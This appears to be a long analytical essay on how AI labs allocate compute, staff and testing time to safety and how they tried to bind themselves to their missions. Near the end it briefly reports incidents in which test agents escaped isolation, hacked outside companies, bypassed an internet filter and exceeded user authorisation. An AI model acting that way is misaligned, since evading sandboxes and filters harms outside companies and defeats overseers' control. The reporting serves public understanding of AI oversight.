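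If staff are right, agents will do much of the safety research too, including some of the checking of other agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, describes how far this has gone. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and want the government to set a standard for what labs must disclose. They calculate from Anthropic's figures that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity as possibly harmful each week, and that people review about 50 of them.

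Reviewing one flag in 2,000 could be enough if most flags are false alarms and the automated filters pass on the serious cases. But it makes safety staff depend on AI systems to decide what they see. The labs have reported that teams may accept code they don't fully understand, or rely on models for work that affects whether a safety test can be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues could not properly compare the labs, because each company chose which figures to release and measured them in its own way. On the public evidence, they found that people still set the broad direction of research and decided whether to release a model.

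## How labs divide computing power, staff and time between safety and products

Safety researchers need the same chips to train a deceptive model, or to look inside a very large one, as their colleagues need to build the next product. Labs seldom disclose how they divide those chips. OpenAI came closest in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its compute to a single safety problem. People who worked on that problem later described what they got, so OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a safety team competing for resources, though much of the evidence comes from people who didn't get the resources they wanted.

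### A promise of 20 per cent

The promise appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Sutskever. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it on a vast amount of compute to do most of the remaining work.

OpenAI words the pledge in two ways in the document. Near the top, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort", which seems to mean the new team. Further down, it dedicates the same 20 per cent "over the next four years" to solving the problem, and it expects many teams to contribute.

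Leike gave two long interviews that month. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said the compute was for "this effort", then added, "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was clearer with Wiblin, the head of research at 80,000 Hours, telling him that the 20 per cent applied to all the chips OpenAI had access to or had ordered, and that it was for the problem, not necessarily for his team. For example, he said, his team might develop a method, and another team good at running things at scale might then use most of the compute on it.

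OpenAI based its alignment pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with the company. One sceptical listener noticed this and asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable models much faster than its spending on alignment. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison. He said the pledge was a lot more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment.

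Many people understood the promise to be bigger than it was. Wiblin introduced his programme by saying that OpenAI would devote 20 per cent of its computational resources to a project Leike would oversee. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company hadn't bought yet. The more generous readings helped OpenAI, at least in recruiting.

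### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the company had never kept the promise. Six people familiar with the team's work all told him it never got close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set its researchers' compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

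The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

Farrow and Marantz reported in 2026 that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team actually had between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. If so, even 1 or 2 per cent overstates what the team could do, since older chips get less done per hour. The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

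Leike told the two reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". But in 2023 he had told Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to make the commitment and that it showed the company was serious. According to the New Yorker article, when he complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

This last detail particularly angered the blogger thezvi. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on the article, he objects that OpenAI made the promise unprompted, let people act on it and then treated them as naive for expecting the company to keep it. He doesn't claim to be neutral about Altman, but the objection is fair if Murati said what the article reports.

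The reports in Fortune and The New Yorker are less independent than they look. The team had only about 25 people, so Kahn's six sources and Farrow and Marantz's four may well overlap. Leike now works for Anthropic, a competitor. But Kahn's sources were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares, so they had a strong reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's leaders have also had two years to publish a figure that would refute the reports.

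The closest thing to a rebuttal came from an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon. He wrote in 2026 that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's "largest and most compute rich research programs". He is on that team, so he is in a position to know, although he too gave no number. His post describes alignment research at OpenAI now, so even if he is right, the old team could have been short of computing power.

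### How the same compute can look like a kept or a broken promise

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or only 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose the chips OpenAI had or had ordered in July 2023 could do 100 units of work in a year, and the company bought more and used 200 units over the following year. The 200 is generous, since some of the chips behind the first 100 units hadn't arrived yet. If the team got 1.5 per cent of those 200 units, the middle of the range in The New Yorker, it had 3 units.

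| What the pledge might mean | Units due in the first year | How 3 units compares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 | 15 per cent of the amount due |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 60 per cent of the amount due |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 to 2 | More than the amount due |
| 20 per cent of everything the company uses, every year | 40 | 7.5 per cent of the amount due |

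The answer also depends on which teams count. If other teams had used 4 units on methods for aligning superintelligence, the total would be 7, more than OpenAI needed to meet the second version. Leike's explanation to Wiblin would allow including those teams' use.

Growth in computing power also complicates the comparison. If OpenAI gave safety 20 units every year while its own use doubled from 200 to 400, 800 and then 1,600, safety's share would fall from 10 per cent in the first year to 1.25 per cent in the fourth. A critic who measured only the fourth year would find a share within the 1 to 2 per cent range that Farrow and Marantz report, even though OpenAI had kept the first version of its promise.

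Growth in OpenAI's total compute can't explain the shortfall in the team's first year. For 2 per cent to equal 20 units, the company would have had to use 1,000 units, ten times what it had owned or ordered in July 2023, and the team lasted about ten months. Kahn's sources also compared the team's compute directly with the July 2023 amount, so growth wouldn't explain their answer.

Only the back-loaded version, with most of the computing power coming later, fits what the team seems to have received. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at scale, and that the team would need very large amounts of computing power only once it had an automated researcher to run. A sensible plan might therefore have started small. But a company following such a plan would probably not have turned down modest requests from a team so far under its eventual budget, and Murati's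 reported reply suggests that she didn't think there was a plan.

The four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI could still say that other teams are spending the promised compute on the same problem, and roon's post suggests they are. No one could check that claim unless OpenAI published the amounts.

### Closing and merging safety teams

OpenAI closed or reorganised several more safety teams over the next two years. It usually described these changes as moving people around, while critics saw them as part of a pattern.

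| Team or post | What happened | OpenAI's account | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | OpenAI closed it in May 2024 and reassigned about 25 people | Altman and Brockman wanted more emphasis on testing models under development | Leike said products had come before safety |
| AGI Readiness | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 | Staff would continue in other teams after their leader, Miles Brundage, left | A former member said the company had turned towards products |
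| Mission Alignment | OpenAI closed it early in 2026 and moved seven people | A routine reorganisation | The company didn't say who would supervise the work |
| Head of safety | Johannes Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026 | One executive would run both research and safety | Another in a long line of departures and closures |
| Preparedness | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved it in July 2026 | OpenAI says it still exists | OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks |

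Superalignment did research on future systems, while AGI Readiness considered whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called her, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Courthouse News reports that she said she left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization". Musk owns a rival AI company and his lawyers chose her because her evidence would help him, but she was describing something she had seen over several years.

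Closing the Mission Alignment team was a much smaller loss for safety research. Altman set it up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news of the closure and includes a disclosure that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic. Achiam became "chief futurist", and the others moved to different teams. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* notes that OpenAI didn't say which ones. The team's seven members were there to promote the mission, so OpenAI could close it without doing less testing, though some of them may have been useful as internal critics.

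The change of July 2026 affected more people. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Chen (2026) described the new post in the same way in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. There is a reasonable case for the merger, since safety staff who belong to the research organisation may hear about a model earlier and get chips for their experiments more easily. But an executive responsible for both can also trade one off against the other, and nobody of equal rank is left to argue for safety.

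A month later, OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assesses whether a new model could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026) was among those who followed up the report, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article on The Next Web that had initially reported the break-up as fact.

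The two accounts may describe the same structure. The Financial Times reported that senior staff had moved to existing teams to handle risks such as cyber and biological threats, and OpenAI also described specialists spread across fields in its statement. The accounts differ over whether specialists who share a boss are still a team. It would be more useful to know whether there are as many specialists as before and whether Jain can stop a release, but neither account includes this information.

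Roon offers another explanation for the closures, writing that when a particular team dissolves it "usually has more to do with people than functions". That fits Superalignment fairly well, since both its leaders had left, and it fits AGI Readiness too. It doesn't explain why so many leaders of safety teams left.

When Farrow and Marantz asked Altman about safety, he said, in thezvi's quotation, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* has "don't really fit with" instead of "don't match". Altman insisted that safety was still a priority, but when they pressed him for specifics, he said only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

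Altman was describing his own taste, so The Decoder may be reading too much into the remark when it treats it as his explanation for the departures. Still, a chief executive's taste affects who gets chips, and safety researchers would presumably notice if their subject didn't appeal to him. In the same article, the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, and a company representative replied that it was "not, like, a thing". Thezvi grants that the term isn't standard. Roon also responded to this exchange, saying that colleagues look for deceptive behaviour in models and monitor the models' written reasoning, much as the Superalignment team did.

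### Safety checks and release dates

Time for safety testing before a release is as scarce as computing power. Safety staff need weeks to test a finished model, and each week of testing gives a competitor a chance to launch first.

Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Sutskever's memos describe a similar incident involving GPT-4 Turbo, in which the general counsel did not recognise the legal advice Altman had attributed to him.

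In another case, Farrow and Marantz report, OpenAI's board learned by accident that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a required safety review. An employee stopped Tasha McCauley, then a board member, as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had just spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that it was "completely ignored". Campbell described what seems to be the same event in court, though NeuronFeed's report of her testimony refers to GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. McCauley said in video testimony that the board had not been confident it was well enough informed to make decisions.

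In all these cases the complaint is that somebody skipped or misreported a check. None of the accounts shows that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI also took considerable care over GPT-4 in other ways, spending much of the time between the end of training in August 2022 and the public release in March 2023 on testing.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test some models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. In 2024 the Washington Post had reported that some employees felt the company had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Automation may well account for part of the time saved, but it helps less when testers don't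 yet know what to look for, which is often the case with a new model.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first. It said it was now releasing Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

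That policy makes sense for a company that does not want to speed up a race, since releasing a model no better than its competitors' puts little extra pressure on them. But it also lets a less cautious competitor decide when Anthropic stops waiting, whether or not Anthropic has made the model any safer by then.

There is less reporting on Google DeepMind, and most of it concerns publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the report on safety tests that normally accompanies a model. It called the release experimental and published a short report some weeks later. In August, Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking a commitment to openness about safety. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The delay meant that people were using the model before outsiders could examine the test results, but it doesn't show that Google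 skipped the tests.

Google DeepMind's research staff have also felt commercial pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research that might help competitors, and that some papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One current employee said the company had blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with a rival. Members of the safety and alignment team wrote in 2024 that the team had grown by 39 per cent the previous year and by 37 per cent so far that year. They didn't say how fast the rest of the company was growing or how much compute the team had. No former member seems to have described a struggle for chips like the one OpenAI's Superalignment team had. This may mean that Google, which designs its own chips, has enough for all its teams, or that fewer people there have talked.

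### Rivalry before the share offerings

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's revenue at about $40 billion a year in August, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. OpenAI was therefore no longer the market leader, and some of its employees saw its repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

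Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a reprint of a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a week in which researchers were both triumphant and frightened. OpenAI said that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The company had tried the experiment after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded. Researchers phoned each other in excitement. The same day, a Tuesday, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he feared that the companies were building tools that could destroy humanity.

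Mallaby tells a similar story about ChatGPT, which he says OpenAI rushed out because of a false rumour about Anthropic. In both stories, a lab changed its priorities on very little information. The mathematics experiment was harmless, but a lab that reacts this quickly to gossip will find it hard to give safety staff an extra month when a competitor may be about to launch.

The report also compares the dates of financial and safety announcements. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June. Three days later it announced that it was on a path to AI that improves itself, and its officials wrote that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week after that, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they were also aiming for an automated researcher and that a global body should eventually be able to slow development. OpenAI announced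 its own filing for a share offering the same day.

A cynic could see the timing as a sales pitch, because self-improving AI excites investors. Some sceptics quoted in the report argue instead that both companies' heavy costs give them financial reasons to delay going public, and that they are using safety as an excuse. The dates fit either explanation, but they also fit sincere worry, since Anthropic had been warning about dangerous AI for years before it had shares to sell.

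The article is strongest on how rivalry affected people's judgement of risk. In July, OpenAI's test agents escaped from a system meant to be isolated from the internet, and some of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Researchers at Anthropic at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies, after it and a testing partner accidentally left them connected to the internet. The companies concerned did not notice any of these incidents at first.

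### Commercial pressure, disagreement or bad management

Writers on OpenAI's safety teams often treat commercial pressure as the obvious reason for the teams' troubles, and there is direct evidence for it. Superalignment researchers believed that the good chips went to work that earned money, Campbell saw the company turn towards products, and testing times shrank as competition grew. But OpenAI disputes the claim about chips, and the researchers' belief was partly an inference, because they knew what they hadn't received but may have known less about who had received it.

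Comparing how often OpenAI turned down flex requests from different research teams would help to settle this. If it turned down the safety team more often than other teams with equally distant goals, its leaders were probably favouring products over safety. If it turned down all of these teams, they were favouring short-term work over all long-term research, including safety. No published account includes those figures.

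Disagreement over which risks matter explains some decisions about resources that commercial motives don't. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism in 2024 by calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", and they put much more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. Many engineers share that view. Leike had made almost the same distinction in 2023, when he told Wiblin that other staff handled the safety of ChatGPT while his team worked on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". Someone who doubts that those problems are real will see compute used on them as wasted, even without a commercial motive. Altman's comment about his vibes is consistent with this explanation, as is OpenAI's decision to keep employing many people to test current models after the Superalignment team was disbanded.

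This explanation favors OpenAI's leaders because it implies that they viewed safety differently, not that they neglected it. But it is hard to reconcile with the pledge. OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. Its leaders shouldn't have published this or used it to recruit unless they believed it, and if they changed their minds within ten months, they never explained why.

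Some of what happened looks more like bad management than a decision about priorities. OpenAI made a four-year promise but left it to a budget process that restarted every quarter, and nobody defined the 20 per cent. The team also seems to have depended on Sutskever's standing in the company to get its chips, and he stopped coming to work after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse then. One disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would make the boardroom fight less important.

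The turnover in safety posts was at least partly company-wide, since commercial executives were leaving too. ETV Bharat lists the chief revenue officer, who lasted less than a year, and the former chief operating officer among the recent departures. The dispute over the test in India also fits poor management, because a review existed and people either forgot it or bypassed it. But disorder doesn't explain why a safety team would repeatedly get less than it asked for. If the company were merely chaotic, safety staff should sometimes have received more than they asked for, and nobody reports that they did.

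For Superalignment, the most likely account combines all three. OpenAI made a generous promise without working out what keeping it would require. When chips became scarce, the people allocating them had customers waiting and did not find the team's problem urgent, and the one person with enough influence to overrule them had left. The later closures are harder to judge because reporters know much less about what those teams asked for and didn't get.

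### When the labs stopped work

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped profitable work for safety reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the view that labs always put products first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

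On 12 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company agreed that they needed to slow down, according to the Wall Street Journal. Altman and Amodei also pledged to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, welcomed this but wanted the commitments to be legally binding. He described the executives as well-meaning but "trapped in this race to the bottom".

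OpenAI paused work again later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI's own account. The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised it to do.

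OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model shortly before a share offering was expensive, and it is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a product there. Like Anthropic's decision in 2022, it counts against the simplest commercial explanation. OpenAI may also have had other motives, since a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product for businesses, and another attack on an outside company would have brought lawsuits and alarmed investors. None of the reports describes who argued for stopping or whether anyone objected, so it isn't clear that a safety team persuaded the company to stop.

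OpenAI first paused after the agents had already broken into another company. Superalignment was asking for compute to work on dangers that nobody had yet seen, which is much harder to justify in a budget. The pauses are therefore compatible with what happened to that team, since a lab may stop when a model visibly misbehaves and still give little to the research that might have prevented it.

The August pause was also short. OpenAI restarted its big training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. It gave no end date for the September pause. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

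## Attempts to bind a lab to its mission

The founders of all three labs expected money or rivalry to conflict with safety eventually, and they set up safeguards in advance. DeepMind's founders obtained a safety board when they sold to Google, but Google never gave DeepMind the independence it wanted. OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss the chief executive. When the board used that power, staff and investors reversed the decision within five days. Anthropic's founders created a trust to choose most of the directors and wrote a policy on when the company would stop training, but in February 2026 the company gave up its pledge to pause. A large body of leaked documents exists only for the OpenAI case, so outsiders studying the other two depend heavily on the people who designed the arrangements.

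### DeepMind's safety board

According to Mallaby, Hassabis was unenthusiastic about selling to Google in 2014, but he disliked raising money and believed that Google would supply enough computing power. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. As part of the sale, Google agreed to an ethics and safety board that would include outsiders. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for this kind of oversight.

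The board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans. By December, Musk was a co-founder of OpenAI and Hoffman was one of its donors. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had invited them in good faith and was angry that they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, and Mallaby writes that he was still bitter a year later. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Musk's chief of staff at the time says that Musk left the meeting convinced that the board was worthless, because Google's people had no intention of limiting their own power. Both versions could be true, and each comes from someone close to one of the parties. Altman had e-mailed Musk in May 2015 to suggest that somebody other than Google should build AGI first,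 so Musk probably didn't get the idea for OpenAI from the meeting, unless it took place very early in the year.

The board's design depended on people who feared AI wanting the same lab to succeed. Through the board, a failed bidder heard the lab's plans, and nothing seems to have prevented him from competing with it afterwards. The board apparently never met again.

DeepMind's founders spent the next few years trying to win independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Mallaby describes significant tension in about 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was more concerned with the near term. Google's founders had a better grasp of where AI was going but no longer took much part in running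 the company. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

The talks failed mainly because DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it, supplied its chips and covered its losses, which were about £477 million in 2019. Hassabis had chosen Google for those chips, so leaving would have meant finding someone else to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent lab can raise enough money, but only with difficulty and with large technology companies among the investors. Google also had an ordinary reason to refuse, since few companies would pay for years of research and then give up control of it. That is partly a guess, because the founders' side of the negotiations is much better documented than Google's.

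The founders had reportedly obtained another condition in 2014, that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. TIME later reported that about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, argued that democracies should lead in AI.

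Hassabis describes the race as going against his wishes. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He can fairly say this about chatbots, which OpenAI first made into a mass product. The claim is less convincing for DeepMind's loss of independence, since he picked the buyer, or for the weapons pledge, since he defended dropping it. Mallaby hints that Oppenheimer might have been a better model for Hassabis than the pure scientist he wants to be, but seems to think it is much too late for that.

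### The memos and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board had far more power on paper than DeepMind's. It was legally required to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, and even its survival. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design.

OpenAI had already weakened one of its promises by 2019. Amodei, who drafted much of the company's charter, had argued for a clause under which OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and start helping it. When Microsoft negotiated its first billion-dollar investment, he put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision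 existed even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he doesn't remember this. The clause stayed in the charter, but OpenAI now needed Microsoft's consent to carry out much of it.

Sutskever's complaint in 2023 was more about Altman's character than about any clause. He believed by then that AGI was close, and he told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". His memo on Altman opens with a list of what he saw as consistent patterns of behaviour, starting with "Lying". Besides the claim about safety approval for GPT-4 Turbo, Farrow and Marantz found allegations that Altman had offered the same job to two people and told conflicting stories about who would appear in a live broadcast. Sutskever argued that nobody could build a safe AGI in such an environment.

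Toner and McCauley, two of the other directors, already distrusted Altman and took the memos as confirmation. Together with Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, they held four of the board's six votes. The four dismissed Altman by video call on 17 November 2023.

Hao, Hagey, and Farrow and Marantz have all tried to explain the decision.

| Account | Main explanation | Reply from Altman or his side |
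|---|---|---|
| Hao | Senior colleagues lost trust in Altman while "boomers" and "doomers" fought over how fast to move | OpenAI took no part in the book, and Altman criticised it publicly |
| Hagey | Directors caught Altman in several misstatements and concluded that they couldn't oversee him | He handled a dispute with one director clumsily but didn't manipulate the board |
| Farrow and Marantz | Alleged deceptions followed a pattern that went back to his earlier companies | He avoided conflict too much, and he changes his mind because the field changes |

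Hao puts the most weight on the conflict of beliefs inside the company. She also objects that a handful of people were deciding in private about a technology that would affect everyone, an objection that would apply equally if the board had won.

Hagey describes something closer to an ordinary boardroom dispute. She reports that, besides the unapproved features of GPT-4, directors learned that Altman personally owned an investment fund carrying OpenAI's name. OpenAI has said that the fund was in his name only temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it. Hagey also reports that Altman led Sutskever to believe McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said. A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been ham-fisted in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

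Farrow and Marantz look furthest back, to complaints at Loopt and Y Combinator, and write that most of the people they spoke to thought Altman had an unusual will to power. Sue Yoon, a former director, was among those who disagreed. She thought he was too caught up in his own sales pitch rather than scheming. According to people on a tense call after his dismissal, Altman told the board that he couldn't change his personality. He says he doesn't recall this and may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

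These explanations differ in emphasis more than in fact, which is not surprising given how many sources they share. None of them says that the directors had discovered a dangerous model. They also fit badly with the theory of a coup by effective altruists. Toner and McCauley had ties to that movement, but much of the evidence came from Sutskever and Murati, who were helping to run the company. (Sutskever has since answered questions under oath about where he got his material.)

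### Five days, and a review without a report

The directors gave almost nobody a reason to support them. On legal advice, they said only that Altman had not been candid. They told Microsoft moments before they acted. Hoffman, by then a Microsoft director, called people to find out whether Altman had embezzled money or harassed someone, and found nothing.

Altman's investors acted much faster. Thrive, a venture firm, had been about to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $86 billion, in a deal that would have let many employees sell shares worth millions. Within hours it put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. Employees who signed the letter demanding his return could therefore go to Microsoft if the demand failed, and might get to sell their shares if it succeeded. Colleagues called some of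 those who hesitated and implored them to sign. Murati eventually signed too.

Toner said the board could either reinstate Altman or see the company collapse. Sutskever came to a similar view and later testified that he thought OpenAI would have been destroyed if Altman had not returned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

A signature doesn't show whether someone was loyal to Altman, wanted to sell shares or feared that years of work would disappear. The directors' silence makes it even harder to say what defeated them. They might have kept more support if they had warned Microsoft and published two or three of Sutskever's examples. Yoon thought the board lacked experience. But its legal power over one executive was of little use against employees who could all leave together. Although the board had been free to put the mission ahead of the company's survival, it gave way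 when that survival was at stake.

The departing directors agreed to leave only if somebody investigated the allegations. Altman had texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a new board on which Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, would handle the investigation. Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board after close conversations with Altman, and they controlled the review. They hired WilmerHale, a law firm that had investigated Enron's collapse.

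In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman could stay, and he rejoined the board. The company published about 800 words. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that OpenAI had published no report on the review because nobody had written one. The lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. By comparison, Uber published a 13-page summary when it investigated its own leadership in 2017. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites the review's finding of a breakdown in trust and writes that people still dispute what happened in the boardroom.

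Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited what it would reveal. One employee said the investigators asked about the days around the dismissal but not about Altman's longer record. Taylor called the review thorough and independent and saw no need for a written report. Some of the lawyers also defended the review. Altman said he believed that every director who joined later had received the oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim an outright lie.

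According to the two reporters, the review looked mainly for clear criminality. The board had accused Altman of being untruthful with it, not of committing a crime, so clearing him of crimes wouldn't settle whether the board was right. A written report could have addressed each allegation in the memos.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders wanted a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's board. They made their company a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. They thought this wasn't enough because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the law doesn't make directors accountable to the public. The trust was meant to provide that accountability. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect some of the directors, with the share due to rise to a majority over time.

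On the weekend after OpenAI dismissed Altman, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, TIME reported the following May. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. At that point, the trust had chosen only one of five directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said stability was a key aim, though she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

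Anthropic was therefore reassuring investors that its trust lacked the power OpenAI's board had just used. The trust would have to act indirectly, by electing directors who might then dismiss the chief executive. This lowers the risk of a sudden crisis, but also the chance that the trustees could act in time if they thought a model was about to do serious harm.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). According to the prospectus, the founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trust holds another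 special share, which lets it elect directors but gives it no income. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trustees still have no direct power to dismiss Amodei.

It is less clear whether the trust controls the board. NPR says it appoints four of the seven directors. But according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the choice. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei is due to sit on that committee. If HeadTopics' description is right, a dispute between the trust and the founders could split six directors evenly and leave the deciding vote to a director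 both sides had accepted.

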